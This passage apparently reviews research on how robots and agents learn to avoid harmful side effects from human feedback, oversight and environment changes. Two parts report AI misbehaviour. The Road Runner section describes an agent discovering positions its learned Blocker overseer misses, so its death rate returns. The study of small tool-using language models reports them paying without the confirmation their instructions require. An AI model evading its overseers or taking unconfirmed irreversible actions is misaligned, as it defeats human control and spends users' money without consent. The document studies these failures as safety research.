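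To check this, they counted how often a trained agent attempted catastrophes that the Blocker stopped. The agent made about 12 attempts per 1,000 episodes while it was still learning. Freezing the network reduced the rate to 3, and also making the agent always choose its most probable action reduced it to zero. A planner doesn't have this problem because it consults the penalty function every time it plans. A network that keeps learning may need something to enforce the penalty, even if the penalty is perfect.

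### The failure in Road Runner

Road Runner was harder because the agent could gain points by dying. If it died at the right moment, it repeated part of the first level, where it scored more than on the second. The Blocker stopped the usual way of doing this. After 16 million frames, though, the agent learned to run along the top of the screen to the right-hand corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. This position looked unlike the Blocker's training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

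The agent found the Blocker's mistakes through trial and error, without trying to deceive it. A household robot could find the gaps in a learned rug penalty the same way if crossing the rug saved it time.

The researchers spent only 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames, then retrained the Blocker. This reduced the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame. Without oversight, the rate was 0.005.

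Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time as the product of three numbers:

C = t × ρ × N

Here t is the time a person takes to judge one observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of example catastrophes needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, the total was 0.8 seconds × 166 × 120, or about 4.4 hours. ρ was low because the untrained agent attempted catastrophes often. Once the agent had learned to avoid them, ρ rose to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent that already avoided catastrophes this well, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days.

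Robots that learn by trial and error in the real world still depend on human oversight. *UniIntervene++* (2026) describes several systems in which an operator takes over when the robot's exploration becomes unsafe or unproductive. One of them, RLIF, gives the robot a negative reward when the operator steps in, so the robot can learn from the intervention even if the operator's correction is poor. But an operator may also step in because the robot is stuck, so the robot can be penalized for incompetence as well as harm. *UniIntervene++* trains a second agent to decide when to intervene and what to do, and keeps a person as a backup.

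### Learning preferences without a penalty

The agent in Frye and Feige's *Parenting* has a neural network that predicts which action a person would prefer in each situation. It uses these predictions as its policy instead of learning a penalty.

The agent asks for guidance before it acts in unfamiliar surroundings. It offers two actions, and the person picks one, accepts either or rejects both. The probability of asking is p^f, where f is the number of times it has already asked in similar surroundings, so it always asks the first time. With p = 0.5, it asks half the time after one question and a quarter of the time after two. With p = 0.99, it still asks about 98% of the time after two questions. It also records clips of its behaviour for the person to compare later.

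The researchers tested this in a small grid where the agent could fall into water and die. These are averages over 1,000 training runs:

| Training method | Deaths before learning the best policy | Questions about the next step | Comparisons of recorded clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 2,300 | None | None |
| Clips only | 47 | None | 51 |
| Guidance with p = 0.5 | 15 | 25 | 6 |
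| Guidance with p = 0.99 | 0.6 | 49 | 0 |

About 50 answers were enough in every case, but answers given before the agent moved prevented far more deaths than answers given afterwards. The answers came from a program that was always correct, so learning from real people might take more questions.

Frye and Feige also identify a problem with learning a reward from comparisons. If a person always compares clips of equal length, adding a constant to the reward for every step leaves all the comparisons unchanged. But it can change the best policy, because routes differ in length. Suppose a robot has learned the correct rug penalties from such comparisons, plus a spurious penalty of 3 per step. The short route takes 10 steps and has a rug penalty of 10, so its total penalty is 10 + 10 × 3 = 40. The 14-step detour avoids the rug but has a penalty of 14 × 3 = 42, so the robot takes the short route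 and dirties the rug. Any constant above 2.5 has this effect. A designer can tune the constant, but would have to retune it for each task.

Learning the policy directly avoids this problem. But the robot then has no separate measure of harm, so an owner can't adjust the slack or attach the same penalty to a new task.

### Which step caused the harm?

Labelling every step takes too long when an episode has hundreds of them. In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) ask for one label per segment, which can range from a single step to the whole episode. The person marks a segment unsafe if any step in it was unsafe. The algorithm, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), must then infer which steps were unsafe.

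The probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities that its steps are safe. Fitting a network to this product works badly for long segments, because the product shrinks towards zero. If each of 100 steps has a 95 percent chance of being safe, the segment has a chance of only about 0.6 percent. RLSF therefore gives each step the label of its whole segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual steps. With enough data, the classifier's estimate for an action *a* in state *s* is

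p_safe(s, a) = safe appearances / (safe appearances + unsafe appearances)

where a safe appearance is one in a segment that the person marked safe. If the estimate is below one half, the action costs 1, and otherwise it costs 0.

Suppose an owner labels ten complete deliveries, and the robot crossed the rug in six of them. The rug cells appear only in the six unsafe deliveries, so their estimate is 0 and the robot correctly treats them as harmful. The detour cells appear only in the four safe deliveries, so their estimate is 1. But all ten deliveries start at the doorway, so its estimate is 0.4 and the robot wrongly treats it as harmful too. If the next ten deliveries all go around the rug, the doorway's estimate rises to 0.7 and the robot stops treating it as harmful.

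If the labels are correct and cover every state and action, RLSF can mistake a safe step for a harmful one but never the reverse. Chirra and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a policy that stays within a cap on the learned cost also stays within that cap on the true cost. The drawback is excessive caution. The false cost at the doorway doesn't affect the choice of route, since both routes start there, but it uses up part of the cap. Under a cap of zero, the robot could not leave the doorway at all.

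RLSF also reduces the number of questions by showing the person only trajectories that contain enough states unlike those in earlier feedback. It asks fewer questions as the robot's behaviour stabilises. In one comparison, this method used about 1,950 queries and worked better than choosing trajectories at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

The researchers tested RLSF on 11 simulated control tasks. It alternates between learning the cost and improving the policy with PPO-Lagrangian, a trial-and-error method that adjusts a price on harm to meet a cap. This table compares it with PPO-Lagrangian given the true cost, on five of the tasks:

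| Task | Each label covers | Reward, true cost | Reward, learned cost | Harm, true cost | Harm, learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Circle | Whole episode | 45.3 | 36.4 | 0.4% of steps | 1.9% of steps |
| Car Circle | Whole episode | 14.3 | 9.4 | 0.8% of steps | 0.5% of steps |
| Point Goal (cap 40) | One step | 26.2 | 24.7 | 34.2 | 35.1 |
| Car Goal (cap 40) | One step | 27.4 | 24.3 | 41.7 | 41.3 |
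| Point Push (cap 35) | One step | 6.0 | 2.7 | 26.1 | 30.5 |

The figures for the true cost come from the best run, while those for the learned cost are averages over six runs, so the real gap is probably smaller.

The method is meant to spare people from judging each step, and labels for whole episodes worked in the simpler tasks. But the researchers went back to labelling single steps in some of the hardest tests. These included the Goal and Push tasks, where the agent touches small obstacles only briefly, and three driving simulations, where the untrained car was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe.

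A script with access to the true cost supplied all the labels, and Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that real people would make mistakes. The learned cost is also always 0 or 1, so, like strict approval, it can't show that a silk carpet matters more than an ordinary rug.

Some language-model researchers also separate harm from usefulness. Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023) trains one model on people's judgements of helpfulness and another on their judgements of harm, then trains the language model to be more helpful while keeping harm below a limit. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji et al., 2025) applied the same idea to models that also accept images, and reported improvements of 34.2 percent in safety and 34.3 percent in helpfulness.

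### Large robot models

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs robot movements. Engineers usually start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recordings of robots. A VLA trained this way may be able to carry a box to the door but have no separate term for damage.

In *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) specified safety requirements, deliberately provoked a variety of unsafe behaviours, and then trained a vision-language-action model (VLA) with a cap on the cost of violations. According to a published summary, this reduced the cost of safety violations by 83.58 percent in tasks where a mobile robot handles objects, while task performance rose by 3.85 percent. The researchers defined the violation cost themselves for their simulated environment, so the results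 show that a VLA can learn to respect a known cost but don't show that it can learn one from people.

*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) obtains its cost without writing rules for a simulator. A vision-language model, which interprets images but doesn't control the robot, scores each camera frame from 0 to 1 on several questions. For navigation, the questions are how close the nearest obstacle is (weight 5), whether the robot is heading towards an obstacle (4), whether it is touching one (5), how much of the obstacle is hidden (2) and how little room there is to manoeuvre (3). Scores of 0.8, 0.5, 0, 0.2 and 0.4 would give a weighted total of 7.6 out of a possible 19.

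That total has no built-in threshold for danger, so the method also uses one label per episode that records whether anything unsafe happened. As in RLSF, every frame gets its episode's label. A simple statistical model then converts the totals into a safety margin, which is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones.

A second network learns to predict the worst safety margin the robot will reach if it takes a given action and then acts as safely as possible. If the robot can stay safe with room to spare, it trains only on the task reward. Otherwise, it trains only to get back to safety. Task reward therefore can't make up for a collision, as it could in a weighted sum.

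Across five navigation and object-handling tests, Tayal and Nambi report 57 percent less accumulated harm than SafeVLA and a success rate 13 percentage points higher. But a machine judges the individual frames, and the questions mostly concern collisions. None of them would reveal what a particular owner cares about, such as a rug.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses a video model to generate what the camera would record after a given action and to estimate the safety cost of that outcome. This lets the robot learn from predicted damage.

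*VLSA* (2025) criticises methods like SafeVLA for treating safety as a soft objective during training, with nothing to enforce it once the robot is in use, and proposes adding explicit safety constraints at that stage. The Pong experiments partly support this criticism, but a robot whose network no longer changes can't forget its training, and the greater danger is that it meets a situation its training didn't cover.

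### Feedback from real people

Most of these methods use simulated feedback because real feedback is expensive. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) points out that collecting results from physical robots costs a lot, and that a robot's unsafe experiments, unlike a language model's bad sentences, have physical consequences.

Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found few studies of people and robots learning from each other. They screened 199 publications and kept 20 that used real participants and measured effects on both the people and the robot. Ten of these were pilot studies with fewer than 25 participants, so the 30-person Kinova study would rank among the larger ones. Their own virtual-reality experiment compared feedback the system requested with feedback people gave when they chose. The unrequested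 feedback better reflected how safe people felt around the robot, which suggests that a robot should accept objections it didn't ask for.

*Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to learning several kinds of preference from people on real robots. Annotators watch two attempts at a task and name the ways the attempts differ, such as speed, carefulness or quality of placement. They then choose the better attempt in each respect. If one attempt is faster and the other safer, they can record both facts instead of deciding which matters more overall.

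A single network learns to score an attempt r(τ | l), where τ is the attempt and l is the annotator's description, such as "carefulness". The probability that people prefer attempt 1 in that respect is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(τ₁ | l) − r(τ₂ | l)))

A lead of 1 point means a 73 percent chance of being preferred. Because the descriptions are in ordinary language, the network can learn that "fast" and "efficient" mean much the same thing. It also uses everything the camera has recorded so far, so in principle it could penalize a habit that isn't visible in any single step, such as speeding through too many puddles.

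The robot learns to match a requested score in each respect, and the user can change the request without retraining the robot. An owner could ask for more carefulness when the silk carpet is down. This is more flexible than a fixed penalty, but asking for carefulness doesn't set a limit on damage, and the robot isn't guaranteed to comply.

The method beat alternatives based on success labels or a single overall preference by 38 percentage points in four real tasks (putting a cube in a bowl, folding shorts, plating toast and setting a table) and two simulated ones. This is strong evidence that richer feedback helps robots perform better, but weaker evidence about side effects, because the figure measures overall performance and not damage.

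### New rooms, new robots and new objects

A neural network learns its own features, so it is harder to predict where its learned avoidance will generalize than where a penalty based on surface type will.

In several tests, learned avoidance carried over to new agents, mazes or robots. The Blocker trained on one Pong agent stopped every catastrophe by others, including one that had previously earned rewards for causing them. In *Parenting*, agents that had received feedback in other mazes needed fewer questions to learn not to trap a box in ten new mazes. Chirra and colleagues trained a cost function with a simple simulated robot, leaving out features of the robot's body, and then used it to train a four-legged one. The four-legged robot caused slightly less harm than when trained with the true cost, but earned 17 to 26 percent less reward.

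These tests changed the layout or the robot but not the type of harm. The results for VLAs are similarly limited. Zhang and colleagues claim that SafeVLA's learned safety is robust to unfamiliar perturbations, and Tayal and Nambi found that *ShieldVLA*'s performance declined only gradually when they disturbed the images. Disturbing the image of a familiar vase is still an easier test than introducing a fragile object that never appeared in training.

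A vision-language model might do better with new objects because it has learned from many images. Without feedback from the owner, it could recognise that a glass bowl is fragile, but not that an ordinary-looking rug is an heirloom.

Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, found a clear failure of this kind in software agents. They trained small language models to use 18 office tools for tasks such as moving meetings and sending emails. The training examples taught the models to ask the user before doing anything irreversible. They then tested the models with 17 online-shopping tools not used in training, some of which could spend or refund money.

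With the office tools, training reduced the main model's irreversible calls without confirmation from 94 in 498 tasks to none. With the shopping tools, such calls rose from 7 in 547 tasks to between 24 and 37, depending on the training data. In one type of task, the trained models paid without asking in 13 to 19 of 28 purchases, although their instructions still required confirmation for irreversible actions.

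Kovalenko and Redchych conclude that the models had learned to decide whether to ask the user based on the tools' names rather than what the tools do. To test a remedy, they labelled each tool with its effect and varied the tool names in a third of the office examples. This reduced the unconfirmed calls only from 24 to 19, which wasn't statistically significant. Their explanation is plausible, but this result doesn't confirm it. The models may also have learned to finish tasks in fewer steps, and asking the user takes an extra step.

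One method of training against bad examples contrasts a good action with a bad one in the same situation. A model trained this way made 5 unconfirmed shopping calls, compared with 24 for a model that continued training on good examples alone, but it also completed 16.6 percentage points fewer shopping tasks.

These were language models trained on generated examples, not robots learning from an owner, so the numbers may not transfer. But a robot could easily make a similar mistake, avoiding the rugs it trained on and driving over a sheepskin. Testing it on the original rugs wouldn't reveal this, just as testing the models with the office tools didn't reveal the unconfirmed purchases.

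## What if the robot cannot represent the cause of the side effect?

So far, the box-pushing robot's state has always included the type of surface. Many robots would lack this information, because their designers left it out of the state or because the robots have no sensor for it. The owner's feedback is then about a difference that the robot cannot represent.

### Removing the surface type

Saisubramanian and colleagues repeated their feedback experiments with the cause of the side effect missing from the robot's state. In box-pushing, they removed the surface type and trained the penalty only on whether the robot is pushing a box. In driving, they removed information about puddles and pedestrians and trained the penalty only on speed. They present the results only as graphs and conclude that the missing features impaired both the learning and the robot's ability to avoid harm.

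In the rug example, suppose the owner gives an exact penalty for every push on the 10-step route and the 14-step detour. Two of the 24 pushes cross the rug and get a penalty of 5, and the other 22 get 0. The robot represents all 24 as the same situation with conflicting labels, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average label, about 0.42 per push. That gives the short route a total penalty of 4.2 and the detour 5.8. The robot therefore crosses the rug, because that route is shorter and now has the lower predicted penalty. More labels would only make the average more precise.

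An average penalty can still be useful if the robot can distinguish places where harm is likely from places where it isn't. If a dog sleeps in one corner on half of afternoons, the expected penalty there is high, and the robot can keep to the other side of the room without detecting the dog. Saisubramanian and colleagues suggest using expected penalties when one of the robot's states corresponds to several real ones. But a robot whose only feature is "pushing a box" can't tell one part of the room from another.

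In box-pushing, the robot still had its coordinates, so a penalty based on them could have kept it off the rug, but only if the rug stayed in the same place.

The driving robot is slightly better off because it chooses its own speed. If fast driving sometimes splashes people, the average penalty for driving fast is above zero, so the robot has a reason to slow down, but it cannot tell where to do so. On a road with three puddles and enough slack for three slow moves, it could make all three on dry stretches.

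### Finding the blind spots

A robot that can't tell safe situations from harmful ones may still be able to learn when to ask for help. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. The car registers an ambulance as a big white car and keeps driving when it should pull over. Retraining it to pull over for ambulances would also make it stop for ordinary white cars. The researchers therefore leave the car's policy alone and train a second model to predict its blind spots.

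They call an observation a blind spot if the agent's action would be unacceptable in at least one real situation that produces that observation. This avoids the averaging problem. If a person approves of the car's behaviour around nine white cars and disapproves once, when the vehicle is an ambulance, the observation is a blind spot, even though a majority vote would label it safe.

Approvals never rule out a blind spot. Suppose that 10 percent of observations are blind spots and that a blind spot draws disapproval one time in five. After one approval, an observation still has about an 8 percent chance of being a blind spot. After five approvals, the chance is 3.5 percent, and after twenty it is 0.1 percent.

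The researchers estimate these rates with the Dawid–Skene algorithm, a 1979 method for inferring true labels from noisy ones. It starts with a guess about which observations are blind spots and uses that guess to estimate how often blind spots and safe observations receive each label. It then uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats both steps until the estimates stop changing. When the person judges the agent's actions directly, the researchers also have the algorithm assume that a safe observation never receives disapproval. They can't do this with demonstrations, because the person's action may differ from the agent's even when both are safe.

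A random forest then extends the results to unlabelled observations. Blind spots are rare, so a model trained on the raw data could do well by classifying everything as safe. The researchers therefore repeat the blind-spot examples until the two classes are balanced, then use held-out data to adjust the model's threshold so that it predicts a realistic number of blind spots.

In the Catcher game, where the agent can't tell bad fruit from good, the algorithm beat a majority vote by a wide margin when the labels came from randomly chosen states. With demonstrations from a lenient expert, it only matched the majority vote, because so many of the mismatches were harmless.

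In Catcher, the expert's corrections steered the agent away from bad fruit before it reached the most dangerous positions, so the agent never received labels for them. If a game started near one of those positions, the agent failed to ask for help. It earned less than an agent trained on unreviewed demonstrations, although it asked for help less often. The researchers improved the predictions by estimating where the agent would have gone next without the correction and applying the warning to those states too.

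The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can detect. For example, ambulances tend to be large and white, and a robot without a surface sensor might notice that a box is harder to push over a rug. But if the robot's only feature is whether it is pushing a box, every push is a blind spot, and the robot has to ask before each one.

Even with a good blind-spot model, the robot still depends on a person, because it will ask about the next white vehicle too. In *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019) took a step towards finding the cause by using demonstrations to identify features that the human relies on and the agent lacks. They then trained blind-spot models to decide when the agent should hand over control.

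### Teaching the missing feature

Sometimes the robot's sensors record the cause of the harm, but none of the features in its reward depend on that cause. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) presents a way for people to teach the robot such a feature directly. In the paper's example, a robot arm carries a mug of coffee over a laptop, and a person pushes the arm aside. The robot has the laptop's position in its raw data, but its reward depends only on features such as the mug's angle and height above the table.

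The method, known as FERL, has five steps:

1. The robot checks whether its existing features explain the push. It assumes that people choose a trajectory ξ with probability proportional to e^(βR(ξ)), where R is the reward, and estimates β from the push. If the push made the mug more upright, a high β fits. If it improved nothing the robot can measure, the best estimate is close to zero, as if the person had pushed at random.
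2. If β is below a threshold, the robot asks for several "feature traces". For each one, the person places the arm where the problem is worst, directly above the laptop, and guides it away until the distance seems comfortable.
3. A neural network learns a feature φ, with values from 0 to 1, that falls along every trace.
4. The robot adds φ to its reward with a weight of zero, then goes back to the original push to estimate the correct weight.
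5. It plans a new trajectory.

Traces provide a lot of data because every pair of points on a trace is a comparison. The earlier point should have the higher value, and the network models the probability of this as

P(s before s′) = e^φ(s) / (e^φ(s) + e^φ(s′))

An average trace in the experiments had 39 points, which makes 741 pairs. Ten such traces give 7,410 comparisons, plus 90 that train the network to give all the starting points similar values, and to do the same for all the end points.

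The penalty weight depends on how much the person's push reduced the feature φ. Suppose φ sums to 6 along the robot's planned path and 2 along the corrected path. With a learning rate of 0.5, the penalty weight rises from 0 to 0.5 × (6 − 2) = 2.

Bobu and colleagues tested six features on a physical arm with seven joints, including distance from a laptop, keeping a cup upright and staying further from a person's front than from their side. They compared each learned feature with the intended one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Most features matched well after ten traces. The hardest feature penalised hitting either of two objects and, less heavily, passing between them, and the learned version matched only its general shape.

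They also compared FERL with a neural network that learned the whole reward from demonstrations. In three tasks, each with one feature missing, FERL's reward was closer to the true one at every amount of data, although the demonstrations contained more points on average (61 against 39). The network has to learn what matters and how much it matters at the same time. Demonstrations also rarely include bad states, whereas a trace starts in one.

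Twelve people then taught a simulated arm three features, using ten traces for each. Their features were far better than untrained ones and not significantly worse than those taught by experts (p = 0.096), though a study this small could easily miss a real difference. All twelve had technical backgrounds. The researchers also told them which features to teach, whereas an owner who pushes a robot away from a laptop would first have to work out which feature to teach.

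*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* handles one missing feature at a time, after a correction. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the approach to robots that learn before they start work. The person first teaches each feature separately with traces, then demonstrates the task, so the demonstrations only need to show how the features trade off.

A rug would be an awkward feature to teach this way. Distance from a laptop changes gradually, but a floor cell either has a rug or doesn't, and Bobu and colleagues expect people to find such abrupt features cumbersome to trace. The network also needs the right raw data. If nothing in the robot's data depends on the rug, more traces would not help. The robot arm received the positions of its joints and of every object, and the researchers had to train on positions alone or orientations alone because the network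 picked up accidental correlations when it had both.

### When the harm depends on history

Even with perfect sensors, a robot can't represent the cause of some side effects unless it remembers what it has done. For example, a rug may survive a few crossings a week but wear out after a few dozen. Srivastava and colleagues use a simpler rule for box-pushing, based on how much of the rug the robot has dirtied when it finishes. The side effect is mild if that is between 1 and 25 percent, and severe if it is more.

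No penalty per action can reproduce this rule. Suppose the rug has eight cells and, as before, the total penalty should be 5 for mild harm and 10 for severe harm. Dirtying one cell is mild, so each cell needs a penalty of 5. But dirtying two cells is also mild, which requires a penalty of 2.5 per cell. The total should be 10 whether the robot dirties three cells or all eight. The harm of a push depends on how many cells are already dirty, and the robot's state doesn't contain that number.

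Srivastava and colleagues add the missing memory with a finite state controller, a small machine that is always in one of a few nodes and moves between them as events occur. For the eight-cell rug, a designer could build one by hand with nodes for zero, one, two, and three or more dirty cells. Each time the robot pushes the box onto a clean rug cell, the controller moves to the next node. When the robot reaches its goal, the controller outputs "none", "mild" or "severe", depending on its node.

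In practice, nobody knows the rule in advance, so the controller must be learned from complete trajectories, each with one severity label. The designer supplies a labelling function that turns each step into a few true-or-false facts, such as whether the robot drove fast or reached the goal. The training data don't include the nodes the controller should pass through. Like Dawid–Skene, the learning algorithm alternates between estimating these hidden nodes and adjusting the probabilities of moving between them.

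The controller classified only 67 percent of new box-pushing trajectories correctly with four nodes. With eight, it reached 91.4 percent after training on just 75 trajectories, and a ninth node didn't help. The driving controller, which had to learn the 25 percent limit on speeding through puddles, reached 89.3 percent with seven nodes and 300 trajectories.

The planner treats each combination of a robot state and a controller node as a separate state, which multiplies the size of the problem by the number of nodes. It then maximises the task reward under a cap on each category of harm and a limit on the total slack. The box-pushing robot could also wrap the box in a protective sheet, which takes 5 moves.

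This table gives the share of 10,000 simulated runs that ended in each kind of harm, with a slack of 20 percent and a cap of zero on both kinds:

| Method | Box-pushing, mild | Box-pushing, severe | Driving, mild | Driving, severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 2% | 95% | 0% | 100% |
| Ranked objectives with a perfect penalty per action | 3% | 95% | 0% | 99% |
| Finite state controller | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

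With a slack of 15 percent, the new planner found no solution for box-pushing.

Memory explains only part of the gap between the last two rows. The ranked method did just as badly when each push over the rug was a separate side effect, which a penalty per action can express perfectly. It failed because it divided the slack between steps. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a total slack of 5, it allowed a loss of only 0.05 at any one step, so the robot could never wrap the box. The new planner could use all 5 in one step.

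The cap of zero also made memory unnecessary in box-pushing. Dirtying even 1 percent of the rug counts as mild harm, so the robot only had to keep an unwrapped box off the rug. In driving, the cap still allowed some speeding through puddles, so the controller could help more. A fairer test of the controller would compare it with a per-action penalty under the same limit on total slack.

The controller also depends on the labelling function to report each event, so it can count dirty rug cells only if the robot can detect that it is on a rug. Srivastava and colleagues generated their trajectories by simulated exploration, so the study doesn't show whether people can label whole deliveries consistently.

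In *Safe MDP Planning by Learning Temporal Patterns of Undesirable Trajectories*, Low, Kumar and Sanner (2023) also learn from severity labels for whole trajectories. They train a supervised model to recognise harmful patterns, then use a Lagrange multiplier to limit the harm. They report that their method scales well, works in continuous environments and outperforms the previous best approach even when the harm comes from single actions.

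### Changing the room instead

If the rug covers the whole floor, the robot can't make a clean delivery even with better features and a longer memory. But the owner can roll up the rug or put a sheet over it. Companies already adapt buildings to their robots. Amazon, for example, covered skylights in its warehouses to reduce glare.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein turned this idea into a procedure called environment shaping. The robot knows nothing about side effects and simply plans for its task. The person has a list of possible changes to the room and a threshold for how much harm to tolerate. Both use the same map, so they can try each change on the map before anyone moves furniture:

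1. The robot plans its route and shows the person a few sample trajectories.
2. The person estimates the harm. If it is within the threshold, the procedure ends.
3. Otherwise, the person picks the untested change with the highest utility. If doing nothing scores best, the procedure ends.
4. The robot plans again with the changed map. If it can no longer complete the task within its slack, the person undoes the change and tries another.
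5. If the robot can complete the task, the person checks its new trajectories and repeats the process from step 2.

At the end, the person keeps whichever version of the room had the least harm. The utility of a change ω is

U(ω) = R_N(π, E) − R_N(π, Ψ(E, ω)) − C(E, ω)

Here π is the robot's current policy, E is the current room, and Ψ(E, ω) is the room after the change. The first two terms give the reduction in the penalty, and C is the cost of making the change.

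Suppose the eight-cell rug lies on the 10-step route, where the robot does 10 units of harm. In the box-pushing experiments, removing a rug lowers utility by 0.4 per unit of area, and covering it lowers utility by 0.2 per unit. Removing this rug would therefore have a utility of 10 − 0 − 3.2 = 6.8, and covering it would have a utility of 10 − 0 − 1.6 = 8.4, so the owner should cover the rug with a sheet.

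The formula subtracts the cost of the sheet from the harm to the rug, so the two need a common unit. Saisubramanian and colleagues had avoided needing a common unit for the task and the penalty by ranking them. The formula also assumes that the robot won't change its route, so the robot has to plan again after each change to its surroundings. Barriers around the rug, for example, would force the robot to take the 14-step detour, so a robot with no slack would reject them even if they looked cheap and effective.

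The robot doesn't represent the surface, which ruined the learned penalty but makes this prediction easier. Its plan can't depend on whether the rug has a sheet on it, so the robot will take exactly the same route after the rug is covered. The researchers call such changes policy-preserving.

The main test used a simulated room with a rug and a vase, where harming either had a penalty of 5. A simulated person could choose from 24 changes, such as covering or removing the rug, moving the vase to a corner, or blocking access to both. The robot had no slack, and the person tolerated no harm. After seeing at most five trajectories, the person found a policy-preserving change that prevented the harm completely.

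Testing every promising change could take a long time, so the researchers also tried a shortlist of three. A program makes the shortlist by comparing changes that produce similar rooms and discarding the more expensive ones. The shortlist worked about as well as the full set. With 100 sample trajectories, the person had to test three changes instead of six.

The comparison put learning from feedback at a disadvantage. The feedback robot received up to 500 judgements of its actions, but its state contained only its coordinates and whether it was pushing a box, with no feature for the rug or the vase. It also had no slack, so if avoiding the disapproved actions made its route any longer, it ignored the feedback and followed its original plan. It could not have taken the detour even with perfect knowledge of the harm. The experiment shows that shaping can work where learning cannot, but it is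 not evidence that shaping is better for a robot that can detect rugs and is allowed four extra steps.

In a second test, a car drove over potholes with an allowed slack of 25 percent. The person could fill potholes or lower the speed limit in particular zones. Shaping prevented all the harm after ten trajectories when the person could test every change, but only reduced it when the person was limited to a shortlist of four. The car that learned from feedback still failed. The researchers attribute this to its limited state, which included only its location, while the person choosing the changes knew where the potholes were.

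Shaping the environment is more work for the owner than judging the robot's actions, because they have to predict what the robot will do from a few trajectories and may have to move heavy furniture. Covering the rug with a sheet protects it whatever route the robot takes, but moving the rug out of the way works only while the route stays the same. Saisubramanian and colleagues consider only a robot that repeats one task. If the owner moves the rug into the hallway and then asks the robot to take a box to the bedroom, the robot may push the box over the rug.

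## What if the person's feedback is wrong?

Most methods for learning a penalty assume that people answer promptly and accurately, and researchers have rarely checked this with real users. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies of robots and real people, and list only two that measured whether the feedback was correct.

### Two mistakes in ten answers

Suppose the robot asks a strict owner about ten pushes over the rug. The owner means to disapprove of all ten but approves two by mistake. A disapproval counts as 10 and an approval as 0, so the robot learns an average penalty of 8 per rug cell instead of 10. The short route crosses two rug cells, so its total penalty is 16. In a weighted sum, the robot takes the detour if the penalty's weight w is above 0.25, compared with 0.2 without the mistakes, so it still protects the rug at w = 0.5.

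The outcome changes if the owner makes mistakes about bare floor at the same rate. Two wrong disapprovals in ten give every push over bare floor a penalty of 2, and the detour has more of those pushes.

| Mistaken answers | Penalty per rug push | Penalty per floor push | Short route at w = 0.5 | Detour at w = 0.5 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | −20 | −14 | Detour |
| Two in ten about the rug | 8 | 0 | −18 | −14 | Detour |
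| Two in ten about the rug and the floor | 8 | 2 | −26 | −28 | Short route |

In the last row, the robot dirties the rug even though 80 percent of the answers were right. More answers at the same error rate would not help, because the averages would stay near 8 and 2. A robot that ranks its objectives and has a slack of 4 steps would still take the detour, because its predicted penalty is 28, compared with 32 for the route across the rug.

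A simple remedy is to take a majority vote for each type of surface. If each answer has an independent 20 percent chance of being wrong, six or more of ten answers will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. But a majority vote discards rare, correct objections, such as an objection about the one ambulance among nine white cars. Rechecking the labels avoids this, as Saunders and colleagues did with human labels for Road Runner.

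### Mistaken beliefs about the world

Votes don't help when the person makes the same mistake every time. An owner may wrongly think that the robot's wheels slip on polished floorboards, and so disapprove of every push past a glass cabinet. The robot then learns that the owner objects to that strip of floor, even though the owner only objects to broken glass.

In *Empirical Evidence and Analysis of a Critical Pitfall in Reward Learning*, Shaheen, West and Zhang (2026) tested whether beliefs of this kind affect feedback. In their trial, 211 people, mostly students, helped an elf plan routes to a cookie across grids full of holes. Some saw grassy maps and others saw icy ones. The researchers told a random half that the ground was stable, and the other half that it was slippery and sloped towards the holes. Everyone had the same goal, and nobody saw the elf carry out a plan, so they couldn't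 learn from the result.

Participants rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. They then gave feedback in three formats: choosing between two routes, dragging points on a route to correct it, and placing obstacles that forced Elfie to replan. The researchers scored how closely the resulting routes matched the best routes for slippery ground rather than stable ground.

The instructions shifted this score by about one standard deviation on both kinds of map, a large effect. A statistical analysis linked about 55 percent of the shift on grass and 33 percent on ice to participants' ratings of the danger. The rest may reflect beliefs that a single rating didn't capture, or participants doing what they thought the researchers wanted. The effect did not differ significantly between the three formats, so a robot can't avoid the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons.

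The instructions were blunter than most real misunderstandings, and a grid is much simpler than a house. Shaheen and colleagues did not test a remedy, but they point to earlier methods that estimate the person's beliefs about the world together with their preferences. Gong and Zhang (2020), who proposed one of these methods, showed that a robot that ignores these beliefs can infer the opposite of what the person wants.

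Watching the robot might also correct the owner's belief. But an owner who always stops the robot before it reaches the polished floor will never find out that it doesn't slip there.

### The rationality parameter

Many methods treat people's errors as random and describe their frequency with one number, the rationality parameter β. (Impact measures use the same letter for an unrelated weight.) When a person compares trajectories A and B, the probability of choosing A is

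P(A) = e^(βr(A)) / (e^(βr(A)) + e^(βr(B)))

where r is the total reward by the person's own standards. If β is 0, the person chooses at random. As β grows, they choose the better option more reliably.

An owner who rates each rug cell at 5 chooses the detour 99.75 percent of the time with β = 1, as in the muddy-shoes example, but only 65 percent of the time with β = 0.1.

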